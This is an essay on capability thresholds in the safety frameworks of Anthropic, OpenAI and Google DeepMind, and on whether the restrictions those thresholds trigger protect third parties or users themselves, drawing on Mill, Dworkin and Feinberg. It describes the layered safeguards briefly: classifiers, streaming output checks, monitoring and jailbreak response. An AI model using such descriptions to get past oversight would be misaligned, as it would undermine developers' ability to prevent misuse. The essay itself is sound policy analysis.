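# Capability thresholds in frontier AI safety frameworks: whom they protect and how strong their evidence is

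## What is a capability threshold, and what does it withhold?

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI developer's own policy calls for extra safeguards on a model. A policy that sets out these thresholds and safeguards is called a frontier safety framework ("frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable current models). Many of the thresholds concern biology. Once a model can give someone with ordinary scientific training serious help towards a biological weapon, the developer has to protect it more closely against misuse and theft. A safeguard can be a refusal to answer, a filter on the model's inputs and outputs, an identity check, or a limit on access to the files that store the model.

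A capability threshold specifies what a model must be able to do before extra safeguards apply. Developers write it down before they have a model that meets it, so that they don't have to improvise just before a launch. They release models below the threshold with ordinary protections. When a model meets the threshold, the extra safeguards apply to the general public, including the great majority of users who have no interest in weapons.

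### From 2023 to the versions in force

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, first proposed policies of this kind, as OpenAI acknowledges in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. It defined "AI Safety Levels", which matched protections to each level of capability, and Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put the protections in place before it reached the next level. OpenAI (2023) released a beta version of its Preparedness Framework on December 18, 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, that eleven companies had followed Anthropic's example by early 2026 and that the frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. METR's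 *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features the policies share, including conditions for halting development, tests that try to draw out a model's full ability, a timetable for testing, and a procedure for revising the policy.

Companies use that last procedure often. Anthropic lists version 3.4 as its current policy. It took effect on July 8, 2026, and was the fifth version in under five months. Three of those revisions reworded or clarified a threshold. The current text has four thresholds: help with known types of chemical or biological weapon, help with novel ones, AI systems placed where they could commit serious sabotage, and the automation of research.

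Version 2 of OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025 and covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Each field has two levels. A model at "High" could significantly widen an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model at "Critical" could open an unprecedented route to severe harm, so OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was redrafting the document because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described the company as still "working on a framework" to codify its training practices.

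Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the third version of its framework in September 2025. Version 3.1, released on April 17, 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels in some fields to spot less extreme risks sooner.

### From a test to a restriction

The process is clearest in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Every covered model undergoes automated tests before release. Testers can't directly measure whether a model would help a terrorist succeed, so they measure proxies, such as how well it troubleshoots laboratory work, and decide in advance what score would suggest cause for concern. They test a version of the model that rarely refuses on safety grounds and give it the best supporting software available, because a determined attacker would try to get the same. OpenAI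 still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because people keep finding ways to get better performance from a finished model.

Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders. The panel can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", which may involve outside testers, expert attempts at misuse or laboratory studies. The panel also weighs how sound the tests were and any other evidence it has, so a score over the line does not by itself mean that the model has crossed the threshold.

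If the model has crossed the threshold, a second document, the Safeguards Report, matches each plausible route to severe harm with the measures meant to block it and estimates the remaining risk. The panel then recommends release, further testing of the safeguards, or stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides, and can do so without the panel. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the panel's members. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. Outsiders may test the model or give an opinion, but mostly at OpenAI's discretion.

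This happened with OpenAI's model Astra in 2026. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. On September 1, after further tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

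For a model at that level, OpenAI's written policy requires a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports more selective measures. The company paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and stopped many Astra workloads until they met stricter security rules, while others continued under those rules. A security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was a second reason for the slowdown. Whether these measures amount to the halt the policy requires depends on when the new safeguards count as "specified", which OpenAI decides.

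Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in October 2024 because it thought predefined tests may miss new dangers or be triggered well before a model is dangerous. The decision now rests on an argument from the evidence, which the company's specialists set out in a Risk Report every three to six months under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve the report. The board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, normally receive it after approval. They must approve it themselves only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' systems already pose. Outside review is required only in narrow circumstances, although the Trust can request it at any time.

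Google DeepMind reviews a "safety case" before it launches a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level. Flynn and colleagues describe the safety case as a detailed analysis that must show how the company has reduced the risk to a manageable level.

### What the user meets

Users don't see much of this process. Judging by the headings of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company contains models in sealed-off environments during research, tests and closely monitors them during internal use, and focuses on protecting against large-scale misuse when it releases them to the public.

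OpenAI's framework groups possible safeguards against malicious users by the claim each would support. The first claim is that users cannot get the dangerous ability out of the model at all, which OpenAI could support by training the model to refuse or by removing hazardous knowledge from the training data. The second is that the company will catch misuse before it does much damage, using classifiers (separate models that scan requests and answers for danger), automatic blocking, human investigators, bans and channels to the police. The third is that the people with access can be trusted, which identity checks, usage limits and features kept for approved users could support. OpenAI offers all of these as examples and does not promise to use any particular one.

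The list of things a developer can vary from one recipient to another also includes the release of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and retrain it to stop refusing requests, so most of the other safeguards work only while the developer keeps the weights to itself.

Suppose a schoolteacher asks Claude why the flu vaccine has to change from year to year. Anthropic now applies its ASL-3 safeguards, named for the third of its AI Safety Levels, to chemical and biological risks. The plan it published for them in October 2024 had four layers and shows roughly what happens to such a question, though the live system may differ in detail.

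The first layer controls access. The teacher has an ordinary account with the standard safeguards, whereas a vaccine laboratory might get adjusted ones if it had passed a check of its trustworthiness and the benefit of its work. Next, a classifier scores the question. If the question passes, Claude begins to reply, though it could also decline. A second classifier updates its score with each fragment of the reply and can stop it partway through. After the reply is complete, a small model scans the exchange in a slower check and passes anything suspicious to a stronger model. The last layer looks for jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model past its safeguards. When Anthropic finds one, it retrains the classifiers against it, and human reviewers handle the doubtful cases.

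The teacher should get an answer about a virus that keeps mutating without noticing any of this. If the next question is how particular mutations help the virus escape immunity, it is harder for the same layers to handle, because a vaccine designer and an attacker might both ask it in the same words. A mistake there would leave the teacher with half an answer or none. Scanning is a drawback for the teacher even when nothing goes wrong, but the classifiers can find the few dangerous conversations only by scanning the harmless ones too.

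### Framework, usage policy and system card

A user cannot tell from a blocked answer alone which rule caused the block. The rule may have nothing to do with a capability threshold, since developers publish several kinds of document, which people often confuse.

| Document | Addressed to | Scope | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety framework | The developer itself | Which abilities call for extra safeguards against the gravest harms | Revised every so often, applies across models |
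| Usage policy | Users | What they may not do with the product, including many lesser harms | In force all the time |
| System card | The public | What tests of one model found, and which safeguards it has | With the release of that model |

A developer's safety framework covers a narrower range of harms than its other policies. Anthropic's covers only catastrophic risks, and the company addresses other concerns through its Usage Policy and its research on social impact. OpenAI's covers only harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI removed political persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it did not fit that definition. The company still restricts the use of its products for political campaigning, but the framework now requires no action however persuasive a model is.

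In practice the documents depend on each other. OpenAI lists bans for people who break its usage policies among the safeguards that might satisfy its framework. It also publishes the results of threshold tests with each frontier model, as it promised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Anthropic's Risk Reports overlap with its system cards, but they cover all its public models at once, and Anthropic has to explain in them whether the benefits justify the risks. Both companies also keep separate documents for their legal duties. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to show how its practices align with Californian and European rules, and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

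### What Anthropic will do alone

A framework can also mix promises with advice. Until 2026, Anthropic wrote its policy as a set of commitments about its own conduct. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, split the policy in two, and the current version keeps the division. For each threshold, one column lists the company's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do. A second column lists recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic believes every frontier developer would have to follow to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic will campaign for these recommendations but does not commit to following them alone. It cites a collective action problem: if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier.

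For known types of chemical and biological weapon, the table's two columns, Anthropic's own plan and the industry recommendation, nearly match. Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and it expects, but does not guarantee, that these will also satisfy the recommendation. The columns differ more for novel weapons. There, the recommendation calls for a strong argument that even well-funded teams are unlikely to get past the safeguards reliably, or to do catastrophic harm with a stolen model. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security close to level 4 on a scale from the research institute RAND, a standard meant to stop theft by states. Its own plan is to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses, and to identify the most worrying threat pathways and share them with policymakers. It does not say that it expects to meet the recommendation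 for novel weapons, as it does for known ones.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in the same rewrite. Williams and Freund disliked this at first because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. On balance they came to support the new version, partly because the old promise had always had an escape clause and they had doubted that Anthropic would stop, and partly because they would rather a company be honest about its limits than retain a commitment it won't honour. They still object that Anthropic largely evaluates itself. Anthropic says it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. It also still commits to delaying in certain cases, for example when it has a clear lead with a model able to automate AI research and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

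So the restrictions that Claude's users meet today are among the things Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do, and some of the heavier ones may arrive only if its rivals adopt them too. Either way, a private company writes the threshold, runs or commissions most of the tests, and decides what everyone else may no longer ask. Whether it is entitled to do that depends on whether the thresholds are based on harm to other people or extend to protecting users from themselves. It also depends on whether the evidence is strong enough to justify restricting everyone when a developer treats a threshold as crossed.

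## What separates protecting others from protecting users from themselves?

Most discussions start from John Stuart Mill's harm principle, published in *On Liberty* in 1859. It holds that society may use compulsion against an adult only to prevent harm to other people, not merely to make that adult safer, happier or wiser. Hospers (1980), in *Libertarianism and Legal Paternalism*, reports that before Mill, Jeremy Bentham had separated laws that protect people from others, laws that protect people from themselves, and laws that make people help each other. Bentham thought only the first kind was legitimate.

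The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), pointed out that Mill's "very simple" principle contains two claims. Almost everyone accepts that preventing harm to others is sometimes a good enough reason for compulsion, but many people dispute the second claim, that a person's own good never is. Even harm to others doesn't always justify interference. Mill noted that whoever wins a place in an overcrowded profession harms the losers, and that nobody should interfere for that reason. So a developer that shows its threshold concerns harm to others has shown only that a restriction could be justified. It still needs evidence that the harm is serious and likely enough, and that the restriction would reduce it.

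Dworkin also found two arguments in Mill against compelling people for their own good. The first is that people know their own circumstances best and care most about them, so outsiders who interfere will usually get it wrong. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart complained that Mill gave the average person "too much of the psychology of a middle-aged man", with settled desires and a clear idea of how to satisfy them. The second is that coercing adults for their own good denies that they are independent people, and that being able to choose has a value of its own even when the choice is poor. A hobbyist who badly misjudges a chemical hazard is a counterexample to the first argument but not to the second.

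### Mill on the sale of poisons

Mill's discussion of poisons in the last chapter of *On Liberty* is close to the problem AI developers face. Poisons can kill but also have honest uses, and the seller cannot tell which use a buyer intends. Mill accepts that governments may take precautions against crimes before anyone commits them, but he thinks this power is easier to abuse than the power to punish, because almost any ordinary freedom can fairly be described as making some crime easier.

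Mill says it would be right to ban poison if people only ever bought it to commit murder. Since they also buy it for useful purposes, he looks for milder rules. He accepts warning labels, because no buyer could want to be unaware that the stuff is poisonous. He rejects requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because the certificate would always be expensive and sometimes impossible to get. He proposes instead that sellers keep a register of each sale, recording the time, the buyer's name and address, the exact kind and quantity of poison, and the buyer's stated purpose. If the buyer had no prescription, the law might also require a witness. These rules would barely hinder honest buyers, but they would make it much harder for a poisoner to avoid detection.

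The register depends on the buyer's fear of getting caught. It is reasonable to assume that someone who wants to poison a relative for an inheritance has this fear, but less reasonable to assume it of someone who plans to kill thousands and may not expect to survive. In that case, the record would become useful only after a loss that no punishment could make up for. Mill's argument therefore doesn't show that a register is always enough, but it does show that a seller should consider measures short of refusal before refusing everyone.

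Mill treats accidents differently from crimes. If someone is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn them, a bystander may grab them, since they presumably don't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, the bystander should warn them and then let them cross, unless they are a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think. Only the person crossing can judge whether the reason for crossing is worth the risk. Mill is stricter when other people are in danger. He would leave ordinary drunkards alone, but he would let the law punish a man for getting drunk again after a conviction for drunken violence.

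### Kinds of paternalism

Dworkin gives a more exact definition of paternalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing something, or by omitting to do it, if three conditions hold:

1. The act or omission interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
2. X does it without Y's consent.
3. X does it only because X believes it will improve Y's welfare, or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good.

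Merely giving people information does not normally count as paternalism. In his earlier essay, Dworkin excluded honest-advertising laws because, although they compel sellers, they help buyers make their own decisions.

That essay also divides paternalism into pure and impure kinds. A seat-belt law is pure because it restricts the same people it protects. A ban on making cigarettes is impure because it restricts manufacturers in order to protect smokers. Dworkin thought it a mistake to class the cigarette ban with a ban on factory smoke as prevention of harm to others, because smokers can avoid the harm by not smoking, whereas people who live next to the factory have to breathe the air. Cigarettes do their damage only with "the active cooperation of the victim". He also suspected that impure paternalism needs a stronger defence than pure, because the manufacturers' loss of freedom can't be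 justified as being for their own good.

An AI developer can easily make the same mistake. Suppose a company blocks every question about prolonged fasting because a few of its users would starve themselves. If a careful user asks why, the company can truthfully say that the rule protects other people. But those people are users who would be harming themselves, so the rule is still paternalist. Its paternalism is impure because it restricts the careful user for their sake.

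The company might reply that people who starve themselves are often too ill to choose freely. That would make its rule an example of what the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg called soft paternalism. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (Arneson, 2005) explains that a hard paternalist is willing to protect competent adults even from fully voluntary choices, while a soft paternalist intervenes only when a choice is not voluntary enough, for instance because the person is under duress, is wrong about an important fact, cannot think clearly, has reasoned badly or has not thought carefully. A grave and irreversible risk requires a more clearly voluntary choice than a small one. Feinberg also allowed temporary intervention to find out whether a choice is voluntary, in a passage that *Mill versus Paternalism* quotes.

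Soft paternalism would let a developer warn a user, or ask a question or two to check that the user understands the danger. It does not support permanently refusing someone who does understand. But Begon, in *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, notes that people have used soft paternalist arguments to ban an activity for everyone on the grounds that many who take it up do not choose it fully voluntarily. A company with millions of users, most of whom it cannot question individually, has an incentive to argue this way. Begon adds that whoever sets the standard of competence may let an existing distrust of certain groups shape it.

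Philosophers disagree about whether paternalism is always wrong. Feinberg came close to saying that it is in the criminal law. *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (2005) describes his view that a competent adult is sovereign over self-regarding conduct, so even preventing a large injury would not justify a small amount of coercion. Arneson thinks this view is fanatical and that every principled argument against hard paternalism fails. Most writers Begon surveys take the milder view that paternalism is wrong unless there is a good enough reason for it. Classifying a restriction as paternalist therefore doesn't show that it is wrong, but it does determine what a developer has to argue. The company must explain why it may overrule people about their own lives, whereas a restriction based on third-party harm requires evidence that someone else is in danger.

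The philosopher Seana Shiffrin has proposed a wider definition. As Begon reports it, a person acts paternalistically when they substitute their own judgment for someone else's, believing it to be better, on a matter that concerns the other person's interests or lies within that person's legitimate control. This doesn't require coercion. If I refuse to help you put up shelves because I think you ought to learn carpentry and won't unless pushed, I am acting paternalistically. The beneficiary can also be a third party. In one of Shiffrin's examples, a park ranger stops a climber from attempting a hard route because the climber's spouse would be heartbroken if it went wrong. Shiffrin thinks paternalism is wrong because it is an "intrusion into and insult to" the person's range of agency, a phrase that Cholbi (2016) quotes with approval in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*.

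Begon reports that few philosophers share Shiffrin's intuitions about cases like the ranger's, and that Shiffrin gives no account of what lies within a person's legitimate control. Without one, the definition is hard to apply to AI. Spreading an infection is clearly outside anyone's legitimate control, so restricting it is not paternalist even on Shiffrin's view, but reading about infection seems to fall within it. Even those who reject the definition can take a useful warning from the ranger case. A company can name some third party who would benefit from almost any restriction, so naming one does little to show that the restriction isn't paternalist.

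### A test in three questions

These distinctions lead to three questions about any restriction in a safety framework.

The distinction depends on who the victim is in the threat model, the developer's account of who might cause which harm and how. Third-party harm requires a victim who has not agreed to it. If the only people hurt are the user or other users who knowingly take the risk for themselves, the harm principle gives no ground for the restriction.

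A developer is protecting users from themselves if it would have no reason left to refuse a request once the user fully understood and accepted the danger. When the danger is to other people, the user's consent does not remove the reason to refuse, just as a factory owner's willingness to breathe smoke does not weaken the case for protecting the neighbours.

We can tell whether a restriction depends on the danger to others or on the user's competence by varying one while holding the other fixed. If it depends on danger, an unskilled user may do something that can't hurt anyone else, but even an expert may not do something that endangers the public. If it depends on competence, the expert may proceed in both cases and the unskilled user in neither. A developer may have good reason to consider competence when careless people endanger bystanders, but it then has to explain how a user's lack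 of skill would lead to someone else's injury.

The table applies these questions to four people who might all want help from the same model.

| Case | Who could be hurt? | Would the user's informed consent remove the reason? | What a restriction may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone buying poison | The buyer, or a person the buyer means to kill | Yes for the risk to the buyer, no for the risk of murder | Each danger separately |
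| An amateur experimenting only on their own body | The amateur | Yes | On a soft paternalist view, only whether the choice is informed and voluntary |
| An amateur whose experiment could infect neighbours | The amateur and the neighbours | No | The chance that the infection spreads |
| A would-be attacker | The intended victims | No | The attacker's intention and the help the model would give |

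It is better to ask the questions about each measure than about the product as a whole, as Mill's example of poison sales shows. His label protects the buyer from an accident, and his register protects other people from the buyer. A shopkeeper who refuses to serve a visibly distraught customer may be acting out of soft paternalism, to prevent a murder, or for both reasons.

The clearest case of danger to oneself is an amateur who tries a home-made remedy that cannot spread to anyone else. Treating a badly injured amateur may cost the public money, but third-party harm has to mean injury to someone else, not a cost that the public has chosen to share. If a share of somebody's hospital bill counted as harm to others, so would a rich diet, and the distinction between the user and other people would disappear. The Rhode Island Supreme Court did count such costs when it upheld a motorcycle helmet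 law on the ground that injured riders might become "public charges", reasoning that Dworkin called very dubious.

Mill also asks whether someone else may help this amateur, which is a harder question. He thought that people must be free to advise whatever others are free to do, but he was less sure about an adviser who makes money by encouraging something harmful, and he left that case open. A company that sells access to a model has a financial interest in its use, though answering a question is not the same as urging someone to act on the answer. Mill's doubt might justify rules against a product that presses users to take risks, but it does not obviously justify withholding facts from an adult who asks for them.

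The amateur whose experiment could infect the neighbours may be just as honest, brave and well informed, but cannot accept the risk on the neighbours' behalf. Mill's rule for the risky bridge, to warn and then stand aside, no longer applies, because the amateur isn't the only one at risk. A developer that refuses to help will probably also be overruling the amateur's own estimate of how safe the experiment is. That may feel insulting, but the refusal is not paternalist, because the amateur has no right to risk the neighbours' safety.

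The only serious difficulty in stopping an attacker is identifying them. Mill thought that even a private person may intervene on seeing someone "evidently preparing to commit a crime". A developer seldom has such clear evidence, since an honest user might ask the same question. Whether the danger from a few people justifies limits on everyone is a separate problem.

Training makes the honest amateur less likely to infect the neighbours, but it makes an attacker more likely to succeed. Giving trained people fuller answers therefore makes sense against accidents, but against deliberate attacks it makes sense only if the developer also has some reason to trust their intentions. Without a clearer definition, "misuse by non-experts" in a framework could refer to either danger, and the two call for different evidence.

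### When one rule has several grounds

Rules rarely rest on a single reason. A legislature may pass a helmet law to protect riders, and a court may later uphold it for quite different reasons. Dworkin admits that the "only" in his third condition is awkward in such cases. Taken strictly, it means that one sincere worry about bystanders, however small its part in the decision, would stop a rule from being paternalistic. Fernández Núñez (2025), in *Paternalistic Interventions*, uses a looser standard and calls a decision paternalistic if its sole or main justification is. That fits ordinary usage better, but it requires judging which reason is the main one, and this may not be clear from a company's published reasons.

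A more practical test is to drop one reason at a time and ask how much of the rule would remain. Suppose a model declines all questions about a toxic household chemical because users could poison themselves or someone else. If the danger to users were set aside, the developer would still want the model to refuse a person who asks how to slip the chemical into someone's drink. It would have much less reason to refuse a person who has just breathed some in and wants to know whether their headache is a bad sign. If the rule blocks both questions, the case for the second refusal depends on protecting the user, and it is weak because an answer might send the person to a doctor. Most of the argument about a rule that serves both purposes is about the restrictions that other people's safety doesn't require.

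Some restrictions have nothing to do with injury. Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, distinguishes harm from offence, which covers things that disgust or shock almost everybody, and from legal moralism, the view that the law may forbid conduct simply because it is immoral. A company that declines to write an obscene story may be acting on one of these grounds, or may just be thinking of its reputation. With no victim to protect, the company may still have reasons to decline, but it cannot justify the refusal by citing a policy written to prevent mass deaths.

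### Does the harm principle bind a private company?

All this assumes that a company has to justify its refusals. In the first chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill says his subject is society's power over the individual, not just the state's, and his principle applies to people acting "individually or collectively", so a company is not exempt merely because it is private. But the principle limits compulsion, and Mill left people free to avoid someone whose conduct they think will harm them. He also generally wanted to leave sellers alone.

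On one view, a company that declines to answer doesn't compel anyone. It owns the model, and the user who gets no answer is no worse off than if the model had never existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a father who doubts that one of his children can manage money, so he leaves that child's share to another of his children, to spend in the first child's interests. The first child had no legal claim to the inheritance, so the father doesn't seem to interfere with the child's liberty. Most users have no claim to a chatbot's answer either. To give them one, the state would have to force the company to help them. Bentham rejected laws that force people to help others, and Hospers says libertarians generally oppose them. Feinberg's theory doesn't obviously help the user, since he wrote about criminal prohibitions and was willing to let a government tax cigarettes partly to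 discourage smoking. Arneson could not find that Feinberg had taken a position on paternalist reasons in private dealings.

This argument shows that a company may be within its rights, but not that its reasons are good. The philosopher Jonathan Quong imagines refusing to lend someone £50 for fear that they will spend it on heroin. He is entitled to keep his money, but both he and Begon consider the refusal paternalist. Cholbi likewise counts withholding information for someone's own benefit as paternalism. Cornell argues in *A Third Theory of Paternalism* (2015) that paternalism is objectionable because it implies that the other person cannot judge well, rather than because of the force or motive behind it. On this view, it is wrong in the way an insult is wrong. If that is right, a user can fairly resent a company for implying "you couldn't handle this", even if the company was free to withhold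 the information. But the complaint is minor when the company is one seller among many, because the user can buy from another.

The opposing argument starts with users who have nobody else to buy from. Mill was content to leave producers and sellers free because buyers' "equal freedom" to go elsewhere kept them in check. If three or four companies make the most capable models and all of them refuse the same question, that check is gone. The refusal is then much more like a prohibition, and Mill regarded measures that make an article difficult or impossible to get as restrictions on the buyer's liberty. He had laws in mind, but buyers are just as unable to get the article if every seller refuses to supply it.

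The companies could answer the charge of paternalism by saying that users agree to the terms when they open an account. That works if the agreement is genuine, but contract law gives some reason to doubt this when people accept terms because they have no alternative. *Unconscionability's Greatly Exaggerated Death* (Russell, 2019) discusses a well-known American case from 1965, in which the court refused to enforce a clause that would have let a lender take back six years' worth of goods because a customer had defaulted on one recent purchase. American courts can void or rewrite a contract if one side had no "meaningful choice" and the terms unreasonably favour the other.

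The comparison is limited because a contract has to fail on both counts, lack of choice and unfair terms, and refusing to explain how a virus evades immunity is not much like a clause for seizing furniture. The idea of unequal power is also vague. According to *Bargaining Power*, an article in volume 49 of the *Wake Forest Law Review*, courts and commentators look for a gross mismatch between the parties, sometimes judging it by their status or wealth, but nobody has formulated a coherent definition of bargaining power. It is also not settled that a frontier model is essential in the way that water or a telephone line is, and a novelist can do without one more easily than a virologist whose competitors all have one.

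It seems most reasonable to expect more justification from developers when users have fewer alternatives. A single developer with many comparable rivals owes users little beyond honesty about why it refuses. It may even refuse on paternalist grounds, just as a shop may decline to stock cigarettes. When a few developers apply the same threshold to a tool people need for their work, they owe a public justification. Preventing harm to others is a much better justification than a belief that adult users can't be trusted with their own safety. Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations would bring that situation closer, because they work only if users refused by one developer can't simply go to another. Where a law requires the same threshold, the state is using compulsion and the harm principle applies in full.

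## Whose harm do the written thresholds name?

In their thresholds, developers mainly describe an ability and the person who would gain it. They seldom mention the people who would be hurt, so readers have to infer the victims from the kind of attack. The table covers the biological, chemical and cyber thresholds in Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which contains Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. Google puts radiological and nuclear weapons under the same threshold as biological and chemical ones.

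| Threshold | Who gains the ability | Harm | Victims | Numerical floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining a chemical or biological weapon and using it, with "catastrophic" damage | Not named; whoever the weapon reaches | None |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Designing and using a new weapon | Not named; a large population | None, but comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
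| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | "Novices" with a basic relevant background | More terror attacks with known agents | Targets of terrorism | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | An expert, or the model itself when connected to laboratory equipment | A new agent as bad as the worst known ones, or production without human help | The public | Same floor; OpenAI also mentions millions of deaths |
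| OpenAI, cyber, High | Attackers short of time or staff | Many more attacks of existing kinds | Not named; owners and users of the systems | Same floor |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | A lone actor, or a model given only a broad goal | New kinds of attack on well-defended systems | Military and industrial systems, and OpenAI itself | Same floor |
| Google, weapons, critical level | Actors with low to medium resources | Extra expected harm "at severe scale" | Not named | None |
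| Google, weapons, tracked level | The same actors | Attacks causing "significant but not severe" harm | Not named | None |
| Google, cyber, critical level | Not specified | High-impact attacks, with extra expected harm at severe scale | Not named | None |

None of the nine thresholds is about harm to the person using the model. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so if Claude declines a question about hacking, the refusal must have some other basis, such as the company's Usage Policy.

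The biological and chemical thresholds also leave out accidents. Anthropic writes about weapons and OpenAI about terror attacks, while Google defines misuse as "threat actors" using a model to cause harm. An honest amateur whose experiment might infect the neighbours fits none of these descriptions. The exception is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties and which covers "attacks or accidents". The amateur still runs into the same filters as an attacker, because a classifier can't detect intent. But to justify those filters as a guard against carelessness, a developer would need to estimate how often careless people cause outbreaks, and the thresholds give it no reason to make that estimate.

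The companies also define the attacker differently. OpenAI's novice has a basic *relevant* background, whereas Anthropic requires only a basic technical one, so a physics graduate clearly counts for Anthropic but perhaps not for OpenAI. Google defines the attacker by resources rather than training, so a virologist with no money would be a low-resourced actor to Google but not a novice to OpenAI. The thresholds also differ in what the model must help with. OpenAI's High threshold requires that it help someone create a known threat, while Anthropic's requires help with making or obtaining a weapon and also with deploying it. A model that was very good at laboratory work but useless for everything afterwards could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

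### How many people, how much money

OpenAI uses two minimum levels of harm. The Preparedness Framework sets the higher one, at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework includes any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least 200 billion, the Preparedness Framework's minimum is 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for money.

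The two floors also add up harm differently. A thousand cyberattacks costing $300 million each would meet the Preparedness Framework's floor because they total $300 billion, but none would reach $1 billion by itself. OpenAI presents the lower figures as examples of what it covers, so it could still include such a campaign, but the $1 billion figure alone would not require it to. The difference matters because OpenAI's High cyber threshold is mostly about volume.

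The lower floor doesn't come with lower thresholds. In the Frontier Governance Framework, the second of three tiers for biological and chemical weapons repeats the High threshold almost word for word, and the third repeats the Critical one. The cyber tiers are nearly as close. So the number of people harmed seems to have little to do with where OpenAI sets its thresholds. OpenAI defines them by an ability, such as helping a novice make a known agent, and uses the number to decide which subjects the document covers. That is understandable, because a laboratory test couldn't establish whether a novice would go on to kill 60 people or 6,000. But it makes the phrase "thousands of people" poor evidence that OpenAI has set its threshold high.

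Anthropic gives no number. It uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning, for the most severe harms from advanced AI, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". This meaning doesn't fit Anthropic's own first threshold very well, because a chemical attack with a known agent could kill a great many people without destabilizing any global system. Either "catastrophic" means something milder in that row than in the footnote, or the chemical half of the row covers almost nothing. The first reading is more plausible, because Anthropic compares only the novel weapons to COVID-19, but Anthropic doesn't specify how much milder the harm can be.

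Google's glossary doesn't settle the matter either, because it defines neither "severe" nor "significant". It describes a Critical Capability Level as one at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and a Tracked Capability Level as one with a heightened risk of significant but not severe harm. Google's phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" is also ambiguous. Suppose a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people by one percentage point, adding 1,000 expected deaths a year. The phrase could cover this model because the attack itself would be severe, or only if 1,000 expected deaths are severe, and Google gives no figure to compare them with.

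American laws define the harm more exactly than European ones. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, sets a floor of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. OpenAI's lower floor follows the statute's, except that the statute counts serious injuries as well as deaths. The act covers such harm only if it results from expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. A hacker who used a model as an assistant throughout an attack might therefore fall outside the statute but within OpenAI's cyber threshold. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with a floor of 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion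 in damages. Amendments agreed when the governor signed it brought the act closer to California's.

The EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk by its significant impact on the European market rather than by a number of casualties. That impact can come from a model's reach or from its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if those effects can spread at scale. The Act's Code of Practice for general-purpose models names four such risks: the kinds of weapons in Google's threshold, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework adopts the same four. "Public health" could include the health of people who use the model, so the European wording leaves the most room for protecting users from themselves. Williams and Freund trace all these laws partly to company frameworks, and OpenAI's framework now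 borrows from the Code in turn.

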